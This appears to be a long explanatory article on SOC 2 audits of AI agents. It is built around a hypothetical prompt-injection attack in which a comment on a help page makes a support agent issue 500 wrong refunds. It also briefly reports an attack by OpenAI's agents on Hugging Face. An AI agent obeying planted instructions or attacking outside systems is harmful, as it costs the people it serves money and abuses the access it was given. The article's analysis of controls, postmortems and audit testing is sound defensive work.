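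In the other case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Fortune reports that on 26 August OpenAI published its review and the outside research organisations METR and Redwood published theirs. That was 37 days after OpenAI's discovery, which is reasonable for a complicated investigation, but affected parties shouldn't have to wait that long to be notified. A first notice can give the known facts and the date of the next update.

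An outside review also lets readers compare the company's account with someone else's. Few software companies will commission one for a $47,500 loss, but an engineer from another team can provide some of the same benefit.

### When the system description must mention an incident

Management also has to consider whether to disclose an incident in the SOC 2 report. Description criterion DC4 covers identified incidents that resulted from controls that were badly designed or didn't operate effectively, or that otherwise caused a significant failure to meet the company's commitments or system requirements. In a Type II report, management describes the nature, timing and extent of each such incident during the period, and how the company resolved it.

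The refund attack is a borderline case. Management could argue that DC4 doesn't apply, because the $100 cap worked and the company lost only its own money. But a stranger used a comment to take control of an agent with access to customer accounts, which suggests a design weakness in the controls against outside threats. Disclosure is the safer choice, and it could be brief: "On one afternoon in the period, hostile text on a help page caused an AI agent to issue 500 wrong refunds over 25 minutes. No customer's data reached anyone else. The company has since limited the number of refunds and stopped the agent from reading comments."

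A disclosure can include only what management knows. Suppose a company's audit period ended on 30 June and the auditor signed the report in July. If an incident on 18 June came to light in August, it would be missing from the report even though it fell within the audit period, and customers would have to learn of it some other way.

The November 2026 proposal that O'Bannon reports may also change the wording of DC4, so management should check which version applies to its report.

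### What a blameless postmortem is

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, including its impact, the actions people took, the root causes and the follow-up work to prevent a recurrence. A blameless postmortem is meant to find those causes without accusing any person or team of bad conduct, on the assumption that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had.

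Google traces the blameless postmortem to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can be fatal. In software, PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem* names the online marketplace Etsy as a pioneer. A commenter on Tom's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* claims to have coined the term in a post for Etsy that Google's book cites.

Google advises teams to decide in advance which incidents need a postmortem. Its common triggers include data loss, slow resolution, intervention by an on-call engineer and a monitoring failure. The example company requires a postmortem for every severity 1 incident and whenever a customer notices a problem before an alert fires. Any manager or engineer can also ask for one.

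The usual argument for leaving out blame is that the person who knows most about an incident is often the one who took the last action before it got worse. If that person expects punishment, saying little is safest. In the refund attack, the engineer spent several minutes wondering whether the alert was false, since most earlier ones had been. The traces don't show this, and an engineer who feared for their job might leave it out. The company then wouldn't learn that its alerts need more detail.

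Blame can also draw attention to the wrong part of the timeline. A manager looking for a culprit would probably ask why the engineer took five minutes to decide, a delay that cost $9,500. The engineer had followed the runbook, but revoked tokens still worked for 15 minutes, which cost $28,500.

Google's companion volume also has a chapter titled *Postmortem Culture*, which describes an incident with a similar weakness. Engineers retried a failed job that erases the disks of retired machines. The job's list of machines was now empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as no filter. Within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. Google blames the bug combined with insufficient rate limits. Reinstalling the machines took two days, although few users noticed.

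Google reports that a similar incident three years later was much smaller because of the changes made after the first one. Google also credits postmortems with reducing its outages overall, but gives no figures or comparison with companies that work differently. The case shows that follow-up work can reduce the scale of later incidents, but it is weaker evidence for blamelessness itself, since a company could have made the same changes after a review that assigned blame.

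### Why "the model made a mistake" is a poor root cause

The support agent followed an instruction it should have ignored, and the postmortem has to explain why that mistake could move $47,500. "The model made a mistake" is true, but it explains as little as "the operator made a mistake" and isn't enough to close the investigation, since people and models will both make more mistakes.

The usual remedy is just as weak. A bad postmortem that Google uses for teaching proposes to "make humans less error-prone". The equivalent for an agent is a new line in the prompt telling it to be more careful with refunds. That line or a better model might help a little, but the refund tool would still accept any number of refunds.

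The postmortem is blameless because the people who wrote the model's prompt and chose its limits might hide information if they feared losing their jobs. Blaming the model doesn't carry that risk, but a finding of "model error" lets everyone avoid examining the decisions behind the prompt and limits. The postmortem should therefore record what the model did and identify which controls allowed it to cause harm.

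### The postmortem of the refund attack

The timeline comes from the traces, the payment provider's list and the incident record.

| Time | What happened | Wrong refunds so far | Loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:58 | Someone posts a comment with a planted instruction under a help page | 0 | $0 |
| 14:00 | The agent starts issuing wrong refunds | 0 | $0 |
| 14:05 | The alert fires | 100 | $9,500 |
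| 14:10 | The engineer revokes the agent's credential | 200 | $19,000 |
| 14:25 | The last token expires and the refunds stop | 500 | $47,500 |
| 14:40 | The engineer finds the comment and removes it | 500 | $47,500 |
| 16:30 | Staff finish writing to the 14 customers | 500 | $47,500 |

The comment triggered the incident, but the main root cause is that nobody had limited the number of refunds, and no quarterly review had calculated how much the agent could pay out in total. The agent's search also included comments that no editor had approved, which made the attack possible. The refund tool accepted tokens after the engineer had revoked the credential, which made the attack more expensive.

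| Action | Owner | Due | Proof that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit refunds to two a minute across all runs | Payments engineer | 2 days | The test copy refuses a third refund in the same minute |
| Limit refunds to 600 a day | Payments engineer | 2 days | The test copy refuses the 601st |
| Remove comments from the agent's search | Help page editor | 3 days | A search for a test comment finds nothing |
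| Check every refund against the list of revoked tokens | Security engineer | 2 weeks | In a drill, no refund succeeds after revocation |
| Make disabling the refund tool the first step for stopping refunds | Head of support | 1 week | The next drill follows the new runbook |

With a limit of two refunds a minute, the same 25-minute attack would have produced 50 wrong refunds and cost $4,750, a tenth of the actual loss. The alert would still have fired at 14:05, because ten refunds in five minutes exceeds its threshold of six. If the tool had also checked for revoked tokens, the attack would have ended at 14:10 with 20 refunds and a loss of $1,900.

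The limit would rarely affect ordinary customers. Refunds normally average about 0.21 a minute, and under the Poisson model used for the alert, three or more would arrive in one minute about twice a day. The software can retry the extra refund a minute later. A product outage would be harder to handle because, at ten refunds every five minutes, demand would equal the limit, and roughly a dozen customers might be waiting after two hours.

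Two refunds a minute is also 2,880 a day, worth up to $288,000 at the $100 cap. The postmortem therefore adds the daily limit of 600, which keeps the worst day's total to $60,000 and still leaves room for the extra refunds an outage causes.

The payments engineer shouldn't wait for the finished postmortem before adding these limits. Nelson and colleagues advise sharing lessons as soon as people identify them. The document should follow soon, while memories are fresh. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests holding the review within one to two weeks of resolution. In Google's examples, engineers circulated the good postmortem in less than a week, while the bad one came out after four months, by which time the incident had recurred.

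Someone who wasn't involved in the incident should then review the draft. Google has senior engineers check whether the impact assessment is complete, the root cause is deep enough and the planned actions are appropriate. For the refund attack, the reviewer might ask whether other tools also limit each call but not the total. The reply tool has the same gap, because the policy doesn't limit how many emails the agent can send.

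### Does blamelessness remove accountability?

Even if a postmortem blames no one for a $47,500 loss, SOC 2 requires the company to hold people accountable for their internal control responsibilities (CC1.5). For reports that include privacy, a point of focus under CC7.4 also mentions sanctions for people involved in the unauthorised use or disclosure of personal information.

A blameless postmortem can satisfy this if it assigns responsibility for the repairs. Google recommends giving the document a single owner and giving every action an owner, a priority and a tracking number. In the example, the payments engineer has two days to add the limits. If they are late, the engineer has to explain the delay to a manager, who can treat repeated delays as a performance problem.

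A blameless postmortem can still include the decisions that led to the incident. For example, it can record that the head of support approved a policy with no limit on the number of refunds, and that the approval form didn't ask for the maximum daily payout. The company can then change the form. If the postmortem recorded only that "a limit was missing", readers wouldn't learn how the company came to approve the policy.

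Deliberate harm needs a separate process. Nelson and colleagues would involve human resources if an employee may have caused an incident on purpose. A blameless postmortem assumes good intentions, so it would be the wrong way to investigate if an engineer had planted the comment. People will also speak less freely in a postmortem if their words might be used in a disciplinary hearing. The company should therefore state in advance which conduct leads to discipline, such as deliberate harm or concealing evidence, and exclude honest mistakes.

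## What does an auditor test over the period, and what do the samples show?

The service auditor relies mostly on records to judge whether the company's controls worked throughout the period, so the Cloud Security Alliance's *Appraising Operating Effectiveness of Controls for Your SOC 1 or 2 Audit* advises companies to keep reliable records of how their controls operate. If the support company's first report covers 183 days, the agent issues about 54,900 refunds in that time, and the auditor may examine only 25 of them.

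### Four ways to test a control

Auditors can test a control by inquiry, observation, inspection or reperformance. For the quarterly review of the agent's access, the four methods would work like this:

- Inquiry: the auditor asks the head of support how the review works and who removes permissions that the agent no longer needs.
- Observation: the auditor watches an engineer export the permissions and the head of support compare them with the policy.
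- Inspection: the auditor reads the record of each review and checks the date, the reviewer and the permissions removed.
- Reperformance: the auditor takes the same export, repeats the comparison independently and sees whether the result matches.

Inquiry shows only what people believe or are willing to say. Observation covers a single occasion, and people may take more care when an auditor is watching. Inspection can cover the whole period, but a signed record may look fine even if the reviewer missed an extra tool. The auditor could find that tool through reperformance, though this usually takes longer.

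A real report shows how much the choice of method matters. In ANS's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), the audit firm A-LIGN examined a British cloud hosting company that required staff to acknowledge its employee handbook every year. A-LIGN asked the Head of Compliance about the rule and noted no exceptions. It then read the handbook and again noted none. When it looked for the signed acknowledgements of 25 current employees, all 25 were missing. The first two tests had established only that the rule existed. (A-LIGN still gave a clean opinion.)

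### Evidence for the agent's controls

For each control, the auditor needs a population, the full set of cases in which the control should have worked. The table lists the evidence an auditor might request for the support agent.

| Control | Evidence | Population | Typical exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access policy | The approved policy, beside the permissions exported from each system | Every credential and tool the agent can use | The agent's credential opens a table of data that the policy doesn't mention |
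| Access review | The dated record of each review, with the export the reviewer used | The two quarterly reviews due in the period | The second review took place five weeks late |
| Change approval | The request, the test results, and the approver's name and time of approval | Every release of a model, prompt, tool or policy | An engineer edited the live prompt and got approval the next day |
| Refund alert | The alert's settings, and a record of who responded and when | About 37 alerts, at one every five days | Nobody recorded why they dismissed an alert |
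| Kill switch | The times from each drill, taken from the payment provider's list | The two quarterly drills and any real use | A queued refund went through after the stop |
| Postmortem | The document, with proof that each action is complete | Every incident that met the company's rule for a postmortem | An action is two months overdue and has no new date |

The auditor should decide what counts as an exception before looking at the evidence. Otherwise, an auditor who finds a review two days late may be tempted to decide that the delay doesn't matter. An audit guide from the inspector general of the US housing department, HUD OIG (2011), requires auditors to document the definition of an exception, the population, the confidence level, the sample size and the results. The guide doesn't govern SOC 2 work, but a company could reasonably ask its auditor for the same details.

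The audit firm CBIZ tested the monitoring control at minware, which analyses software teams' productivity, by inspecting the monitoring tool, its alert settings, a review and the most recent alerts (*SOC 2 Type II Report*, 2025). Recent alerts show that the system works now, but for the support agent, alerts spread over all six months would be better evidence, because they could reveal a month in which nobody responded.

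### Is the list complete?

An auditor can sample only from the list the company provides, so a missing record has no chance of selection. CBIZ describes four checks that it combines where possible for lists generated by a system. Applied to a list of refunds from the support agent's traces, they would be:

1. Inspect the source. The auditor confirms that the list comes from the full trace store and not from a 10% sample.
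2. Inspect the query. A filter on the agent's current version number would leave out every refund by earlier versions.
3. Compare the list with the source. Here the payment provider's own list is a better comparison, because the agent's software doesn't produce it.
4. Look for gaps in numbering or time. Six hours without a refund on a weekday would need an explanation.

The list an auditor samples from can decide the result. If the auditor takes the list of changes from the company's change requests, every change on it will have a request, and a prompt that an engineer edited in a web console without a request will be missing. The auditor should start from the history of the live configuration and trace each change back to its request. A list of declared incidents also leaves out any that staff wrongly dismissed, so comparing it with the alerts and with customers' complaints about refunds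 would help.

A bigger sample doesn't make up for a bad list. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of US public companies, and according to its *AS 1105*, more evidence of the same type can't compensate for poor quality. The same reasoning applies to SOC 2 examinations, although PCAOB standards don't cover them.

The AICPA may soon clarify auditors' duties on this. In February 2026 its Auditing Standards Board proposed changes to the general attestation standards, which cover SOC 2 examinations. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026) explains that the changes would bring the evidence rules closer to those for financial statement audits. In an examination, the auditor would evaluate whether information is precise and detailed enough, and obtain evidence that it is accurate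 and complete. The US government's audit office, GAO (2026), agrees with this approach. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) reports that the board had received 23 responses but issued no final standard by 22 August. If adopted, the changes will apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026). An auditor who already checks lists as CBIZ does might have little to change.

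### Testing an automated control once

The refund tool's $100 cap operates 54,900 times in the period, but an auditor may need to test it only once. The auditor reads the code, then asks an engineer to request refunds of $100 and $101 in the test copy. The first should succeed and the second should fail. Repeating the test would add almost nothing, because the same code will treat every later request for $101 the same way.

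Testing the refund cap once is enough only if the code stayed the same or the auditor also tests each new version. The auditor therefore tests the controls over changes by checking who can alter the refund tool, whether every release had approval, and whether the live version matches the approved one. If an engineer could have raised the cap to $1,000 for a weekend without leaving a record, the test shows only what the cap was that day. The auditor also needs to try each route to a refund, because a cap on the agent's own calls might not apply to refunds that a queue retries.

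Some survey evidence suggests that automated controls fail less often than manual ones. KPMG (2024) reviewed more than 400 assurance reports from 2021 to 2023 and found that 89% of the exceptions in tests of operating effectiveness concerned manual controls. About half of the reports followed ISAE 3402, an international standard for controls that affect customers' financial reporting, so the figure isn't specific to SOC 2. It also isn't a failure rate, because we don't know how many controls of each kind the auditors tested. If auditors test an automated control once and a manual one 25 times, they have far more chances to find an exception in the manual control.

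### When the control is itself a language model

Suppose the company adds a second model that reads each ticket and blocks the refund if the ticket seems to contain an injected instruction. The company pins the model's version, and nobody changes its prompt during the period. By the usual reasoning, the auditor could test the model with one ticket that contains an injected instruction, and stop testing if it blocks the refund.

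That reasoning doesn't hold here, partly because the model may judge the same ticket differently on another run. Anthropic's command classifier missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands in the company's experiment. At that rate, it would pass a test of one randomly chosen dangerous command 89% of the time, but a test of 25 only about 5% of the time.

Removing the randomness wouldn't solve the problem either. The cap just compares two numbers, so an engineer can read the code and know how it will treat amounts nobody has tested. No one can predict a language model's behavior by reading it like this. A model that always blocks one hostile ticket may always let through another that makes the same request in different words.

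Auditors have little official guidance on testing AI systems. In *What Does the AICPA Require of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023, updated April 2026), two Schellman auditors write that they have nothing authoritative from the AICPA to cite, and that the attestation standards make no exception to normal procedure for AI. After gaining a thorough understanding of an AI system's design, data handling and configuration, they would evaluate its security and privacy controls much as they would any other system's. They also warn against using AI directly to prepare financial statements, because it often supplies a "best guess". A control that relies on a model's guess has a similar problem.

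The auditor can test the control in two parts. Ordinary code sends every ticket to the second model and refuses the refund if the model objects, and one test of that code is enough as long as the change controls work. The model's judgement needs repeated tests, as a human reviewer's would. For example, the company could run 200 labelled tickets through the model every month, half of them hostile, and require it to block at least 95 of the 100 hostile ones and no more than 2 of the others. The auditor could then inspect six months of results and reperform one of the runs. The company would need to update the hostile tickets regularly, because attackers change their wording.

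### What a sample of 25 refunds shows

Suppose the company includes processing integrity in its report. The auditor checks a random sample of 25 of the 54,900 refunds against the written refund rules and finds no errors.

If the true failure rate were p, the probability that 25 random refunds contained no failures would be (1 − p)^25. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or 11.3%. A higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time, so 11.3% is the upper limit at 95% confidence, or about 6,200 wrong refunds in the period. The true number may well be zero, but the sample is too small to rule out several thousand.

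The last column of the table below assumes that the 14:00 attack happened during the audit period, so its 500 wrong refunds are mixed in with the 54,900 ordinary ones.

| Random sample with no exceptions | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Refunds out of 54,900 | Chance of missing all 500 wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 6,200 | 80% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 2,670 | 58% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 820 | 16% |
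| 500 | 0.6% | 330 | 1% |

The auditor would need a sample of about 330 to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 500. Even then, any of the 500 in the sample would pass a test of the $100 cap alone.

One wrong refund in a sample of 25 raises the limit from 11.3% to 17.6%, or about 9,700 refunds. Auditors can look up such limits in the AICPA's sampling guide, part of which appears in McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*. For a sample of 200, the table gives 1.5% with no exceptions and 2.4% with one.

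The size of the population makes little difference. A clean sample of 25 from only 250 refunds would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 10%. How the auditor draws the sample matters more. The calculation assumes every refund has the same chance of selection, so it doesn't hold if the company chooses the 25 or if they all come from the last month.

### How auditors choose the sample size

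Auditors generally choose sample sizes using professional judgement and their firm's policy. An older AICPA guide to audit sampling doesn't require auditors who use nonstatistical sampling to compare their sample size with a statistically calculated one, but it provides statistical examples to help them choose a size. Linford & Co publishes the tables it uses as guidelines for SOC 1 and SOC 2 examinations, including a separate one for populations of 250 or more, and says they align with the AICPA's guidance. The firm also considers how serious a failure of the control would be and how many failures would be acceptable.

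For controls that operate less often, an unnamed practitioner commenting in Audit Assistant's *What is an appropriate way to select a sample for compliance testing?* reported testing the only instance of an annual control, two of the four instances of a quarterly one, and two to four of the twelve instances of a monthly one. One person's comment is weak evidence of general practice. A-LIGN's test sampled 25 employees, so samples of that size do occur in real SOC 2 reports.

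These sample sizes make more sense if the sample is only part of the evidence. An auditor who has read the refund tool's code, tested the alert and checked the change records has other evidence that refunds follow the rules. But that evidence covers the parts of the process that run in code, such as the refund cap. There is less evidence about how well the agent decides whether a refund is due, so a sample of 25 is a weaker basis for trusting that decision than for trusting the cap.

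### Checking every refund

Refund records are digital, so for some tests the auditor can query all 54,900 refunds instead of sampling them. The query can check that each refund was for $100 or less, matches an entry on the payment provider's list, applies to a payment that belongs to the customer who opened the ticket, and followed a payment lookup in the same run. It can also count refunds in each five-minute period. The auditor would spot the attack immediately, because the count would be 100 instead of the usual one or so.

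Testing every record removes what the PCAOB's *AS 2315* calls sampling risk, the possibility that a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than the full set of records would. Nonsampling risk remains, which the PCAOB defines as all audit risk that doesn't come from sampling. For example, the query might contain an error, or the software might have failed to record some calls.

For an agent, the main remaining problem is wrong actions that its permissions allowed. Suppose a customer falsely claims to have cancelled a subscription in March, and the agent refunds $60 because of that claim. The customer and the payment are genuine and the amount is under the cap, so the refund passes every condition in the query. Somebody would have to compare the ticket with the account's history to find the mistake.

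Because the company deletes ticket text within 30 days, an auditor who starts work at the end of the period can read the tickets behind only about 9,000 of the 54,900 refunds. Visiting during the period would let the auditor read more. The company could also have a reviewer check 20 random refunds every week while the text is available, and keep each verdict with a short reason. If all 520 refunds checked over 26 weeks were right, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.6%, provided the reviewer notices mistakes reliably. The auditor could test the reviewer's reliability by rechecking some of the latest 20.

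### Controls that did not operate

Some controls may not be needed for six months. If no incident occurs, for example, nobody uses the kill switch in a real incident, so the auditor has no such case to test.

If nothing triggers a control during the audit period, the auditor can report that it did not operate. CBIZ did this in its report on minware for the control that requires staff to document, assess and resolve security issues. It read the incident response plan and inspected the list of incidents, which was empty. It then reported "Control did not operate" and gave the absence of incidents as the reason. At least nine of minware's controls have a result of this kind, including the removal of access when an employee leaves. Strike Graph, a compliance software vendor, says that auditors don't treat such a case as a control failure and that it doesn't harm the report's conclusion.

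A reader can easily miss the note about incident handling because it appears only in the detailed test results. Management's assertion and the auditor's letter mention controls that did not operate, but only those under CC6.5, the criterion on disposing of equipment.

An empty incident list may also mean that nobody noticed an incident, so the auditor should check that the alerts worked throughout the period.

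CBIZ inspected minware's annual incident response exercise, a tabletop exercise in which staff talk through an invented incident, and noted no exceptions. For an agent, such an exercise can show whether people know who makes decisions, but not whether the refund tool rejects an old token. Testing that requires a technical drill in which someone triggers the kill switch and then refunds are attempted.

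The company can make the drill itself a control: "Every quarter, the company tests the agent's kill switch, and no refund succeeds more than 60 seconds after someone triggers it." That control operates twice in the period, so the auditor can inspect both results even if no real incident occurs. A missed drill would be an exception, and so would a refund that succeeds 61 seconds after the trigger.

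Two successful drills are weak statistical evidence, because by the formula used for the refunds they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. A stronger reason to trust the switch is that ordinary code checks it before every refund, so a successful test should remain valid until somebody changes the code, the tokens or the settings. The drills give much less assurance about how quickly someone will decide to use the switch, because the person on duty knows that a drill is due that week.

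## How much should a customer rely on a clean report?

A clean report is good evidence that the listed controls existed and worked during the period, if the auditor did the job properly. It is weak evidence about anything else, which for an AI agent often includes how many mistakes it makes and how it responds to an attack. A customer therefore has to check what the report covers, since even an accurate report can leave out the agent, and how carefully the auditor worked, since the report may list agent controls that nobody really tested.

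### What an accurate report can leave out

Suppose a customer receives the support company's first SOC 2 report, which covers only security and has a clean opinion. The company chose that category, drew the system's boundaries and wrote the controls. The report could be entirely accurate even if 2% of the agent's replies contained a false statement, which would affect 40 tickets a day, or 7,320 over the 183 days. None of the company's security controls measures whether replies are right, so the auditor had no reason to count the wrong ones.

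The same report may contain nothing about how the agent behaves under attack. The auditor can confirm that the refund tool refuses a $101 refund even if no one has tested how the agent responds to an instruction planted in a ticket. Many vendors also hire testers to attack their systems once a year, but those testers may attack only the network and the website. A customer should ask whether they also attacked the agent.

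According to *AI Accuracy*, by the accounting firm Sensiba, SOC reports focus on IT controls and were not designed to validate the accuracy of an AI system. This is true of a security-only report, but a company that includes processing integrity can have its agent's outputs examined. Sensiba recommends filling the gap with accuracy reports, which it sells.

A report can also become outdated. If the audit period ended on 30 June and the customer reads the report in December, the vendor may since have moved the agent to a new model and given it a tool that cancels subscriptions. Vendors often cover the gap with a bridge letter, in which management states that the controls haven't materially changed, but the auditor doesn't test that statement. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, written by lawyers, warns customers against treating a SOC 2 report as real-time assurance and suggests asking what has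 changed since the vendor received it.

Some vendors describe themselves as "SOC 2 certified", but a SOC 2 report is not a certification, as Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* explains. A certificate normally means that the holder met a fixed standard, whereas a SOC 2 opinion concerns controls that the company selected. A badge on a website therefore doesn't show a customer which controls apply to the agent.

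### Fast and cheap reports

In February 2026, members of the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group warned that some examinations had become too quick to be reliable. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes dozens of software vendors that help companies prepare for a SOC 2 report. Some promise "compliance" in weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors aren't accounting firms and can't sign a report. Some advertise thousands of reports a year and refer clients to networks of accounting firms, which are often small and sometimes have overseas operations. Sean Linton, who chairs the working group, sees signs that speed may be reducing quality and objectivity.

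A rushed auditor is likely to rely on inquiry, because asking about a control is much quicker than checking it. Templates save even more time. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, a member of the working group, describes reports that are identical apart from the client's logo. Templates are a particular problem for agents because they were probably written for ordinary software companies. A report based on one will cover passwords, laptops and firewalls but is unlikely to cover a limit on total refunds.

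The people giving this warning have a commercial interest in it. Linton works for EisnerAmper, and other members quoted in the article work for Schellman, Baker Tilly and Fortreum, firms that compete with the cheap providers. The AICPA, whose members include such firms, publishes the magazine. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. Their critics agree that software that collects evidence directly from a client's systems is better than dozens of screenshots. For an agent that makes 12,000 tool calls a day, automatic collection may be the only practical way to get complete records. The auditor still has to decide which records matter and whether they are accurate.

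Referrals can also compromise an auditor's independence. A firm that gets most of its work from one software vendor may hesitate to give that vendor's client a qualified opinion. According to an April 2026 article cited by KPMG, which itself sells audits, undue influence and self-interest are the most common threats in such arrangements.

The AICPA has responded through peer review, in which one accounting firm checks a sample of another's completed work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert to reviewers. The AICPA advises them that a single SOC 2 file is often too little to judge a firm by, and asks them to consider whether the firm's timelines are reasonable and its work fits each client. A reviewer who sees signs of trouble may compare about five engagements led by different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes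 and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably classify the engagements as "nonconforming", meaning the firm didn't follow professional standards in all material respects. The firm may then have to revise its quality management or have an outsider review its finished engagements.

The AICPA planned to add further scrutiny of SOC 2 peer reviews from 1 June 2026. Its staff would identify upcoming reviews of firms that perform SOC 2 work, contact the lead reviewers early and help them choose which engagements to examine. In a separate programme that began in the mid-2010s, subject experts recheck some reviewers' conclusions.

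Comparing five engagements is a good way to catch templated reports, because two identical reports are enough to reveal a template. It is less likely to catch occasional bad work. If one in ten of a firm's reports were poor, a random sample of five would include none of them 59% of the time. Peer review also happens after the firm has signed its reports, so a customer may rely on a bad one for a year or more before anyone questions it.

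A large customer can make the same comparison itself. A bank with hundreds of suppliers probably holds several reports from the same audit firm. The standard parts will match in any case, but the system descriptions, risks and test details should differ because the reports cover different companies.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused Delve, the compliance start-up that arranged LiteLLM's security certifications, of selling fake compliance. DeepDelver (2026) alleges in *Delve* that the company invented evidence and wrote the conclusions for audit firms that approved them without proper checks. According to Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026), the allegedly invented evidence included minutes of board meetings and results of tests that never took place. DeepDelver also cites a leaked spreadsheet linked to hundreds of draft reports,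 and claims that 99.8% of the SOC 2 reports had identical text, including the grammatical errors.

Delve denies the accusations. According to Blasting News, Delve says it doesn't issue compliance reports, and that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions. It also says it gives clients templates for documenting their processes, not "pre-filled evidence". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* adds that Delve attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. DeepDelver called Delve's reply clumsy and said it left several accusations unanswered.

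Identical text alone wouldn't prove fraud. All SOC 2 reports use the same criteria, auditors' letters follow standard wording, and two small companies on the same cloud host may well have the same controls. The leaked documents were also drafts. Minutes of a meeting that never took place would be much harder to explain, but an investigator would need records and testimony from the clients and the auditors to establish that there was no meeting.

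Some of Delve's business partners have acted without waiting for an investigation. Inc. reports that Delve's clients Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced moves to rival platforms. *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a blog post by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, says the start-up investor Y Combinator asked Delve to leave its programme around 3 April. The post also discusses a separate accusation that Delve sold another company's software as its own, so the request isn't evidence about the audit reports in particular. Clients and investors may also leave because of bad publicity, even if an accusation is false. None of these accounts reports a finding by a court or regulator.

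Mondaq describes the dispute as still unfolding and says the alleged conduct is probably not the norm, though nobody can tell how widespread it is. However common it is, the consequences for a customer could be serious. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that if the reports were flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable. For example, a clinic that sent patient data to a vendor because of a fake report might have to explain to its regulator why it accepted the report.

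### Why a sound report is still useful

Despite its warnings, Mondaq considers SOC 2 a valuable and widely trusted way to assess controls when auditors do the work properly. The examination makes a company turn good intentions into routines. Before its first examination, the support company might have relied on an engineer to remember that the agent had a powerful credential. To get a clean report, it has to name an owner for the credential, review it on schedule and give the auditor the records. Linton adds that companies that care about customers' data see an auditor's findings as a chance to improve.

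These routines are especially useful for an agent because nobody can prevent all of a model's mistakes, and controls over access, changes and incidents determine how much damage each mistake does. In the refund attack, a limit on refunds and a check for revoked tokens would have prevented most of the loss, even though the model would still have followed the planted instruction. High accuracy on ordinary tickets would not have reduced the loss.

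The argument is good, but it depends on the company having chosen controls that limit the total damage. The support company lacked such a control and could still have received a clean report the week before the attack. There is also little evidence on outcomes. The Journal of Accountancy's February article, for instance, does not compare incidents at companies with and without SOC 2 reports.

Without a report, most customers would have to send the vendor a questionnaire and trust the answers, which is even weaker evidence. At the cloud company ANS, for example, a questionnaire might well not have revealed the missing handbook acknowledgements that the auditor found.

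### What a company can add to a SOC 2 report

Several other schemes test parts of an AI deployment that SOC 2 may leave out. They differ mainly in whether anyone tests the agent itself.

The Cloud Security Alliance publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a list of control objectives for AI systems. It also runs STAR for AI, a public registry of companies that have assessed themselves or passed an outside assessment. At the first level, a company fills in a questionnaire about its own controls. Customers can see which controls the company claims to have, and a false public answer would be embarrassing, but no outsider has tested the controls.

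ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. An outside body audits the organisation and issues a certificate. Sensiba (2026) announced its accreditation for a rival standard, which it says evaluates individual agents, whereas ISO 42001 concerns governance across the organisation. Sensiba sells audits against both. A company with an ISO 42001 certificate should have assessed the risk of wrong refunds, but the certificate doesn't show that anyone tried to trick the support agent into issuing one.

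The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched that other standard, AIUC-1, in 2025. According to Sensiba, an auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, while AIUC tests the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts. Schellman (2026), the first authorised auditor, says the agent's behaviour is tested every quarter. Sensiba reports that AIUC also updates the standard quarterly. Sensiba's first full assessment was of Cresta, whose AI platform for customer service does work much like the support agent's.

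AIUC maintains its own standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells insurance for AI agents. An insurer that pays when a certified agent fails has a good reason to test it rigorously. But AIUC also benefits when more companies are certified, and no separate body appears to check its technical tests. In a SOC 2 examination, by contrast, the AICPA writes the criteria and an independent firm forms the opinion.

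The tests behind KPMG's certificate can't rule out a successful attack. CFO Dive reports that KPMG put its agent platform, aIQ Capture, through more than 900 technical tests covering hallucinations, harmful content, prompt injection and other problems. KPMG says the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. Even if all 900 had been prompt injections chosen at random from those that attackers use, and every attack had failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.33% at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who sent 300 hostile tickets would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker could also learn from failed attempts and adapt.

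Agreed-upon procedures are better suited to measuring ordinary errors. The company and an accounting firm agree on specific steps, and the accountant carries them out and reports the results without an overall opinion. For the support agent, the accountant might draw 200 refunds at random and compare each with the written rules. If four were wrong, the error rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8% to 5.0%, or between about 2 and 15 wrong refunds a day. A SOC 2 report rarely gives a customer a figure like that. However, the company helps choose the steps, so it could leave out the types of ticket that its agent handles badly.

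The AICPA announced its partnership with AIUC in October 2026. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the result as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. Bramwell reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, though they are describing their own product. The combination makes sense in principle because it would join months of evidence about controls with direct tests of the agent. It is still a pilot, so customers can't yet see how well the two parts fit together.

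| Addition | What it tests | Who tests | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR for AI, first level | The company's claims about its AI controls | The company itself | Usually every year |
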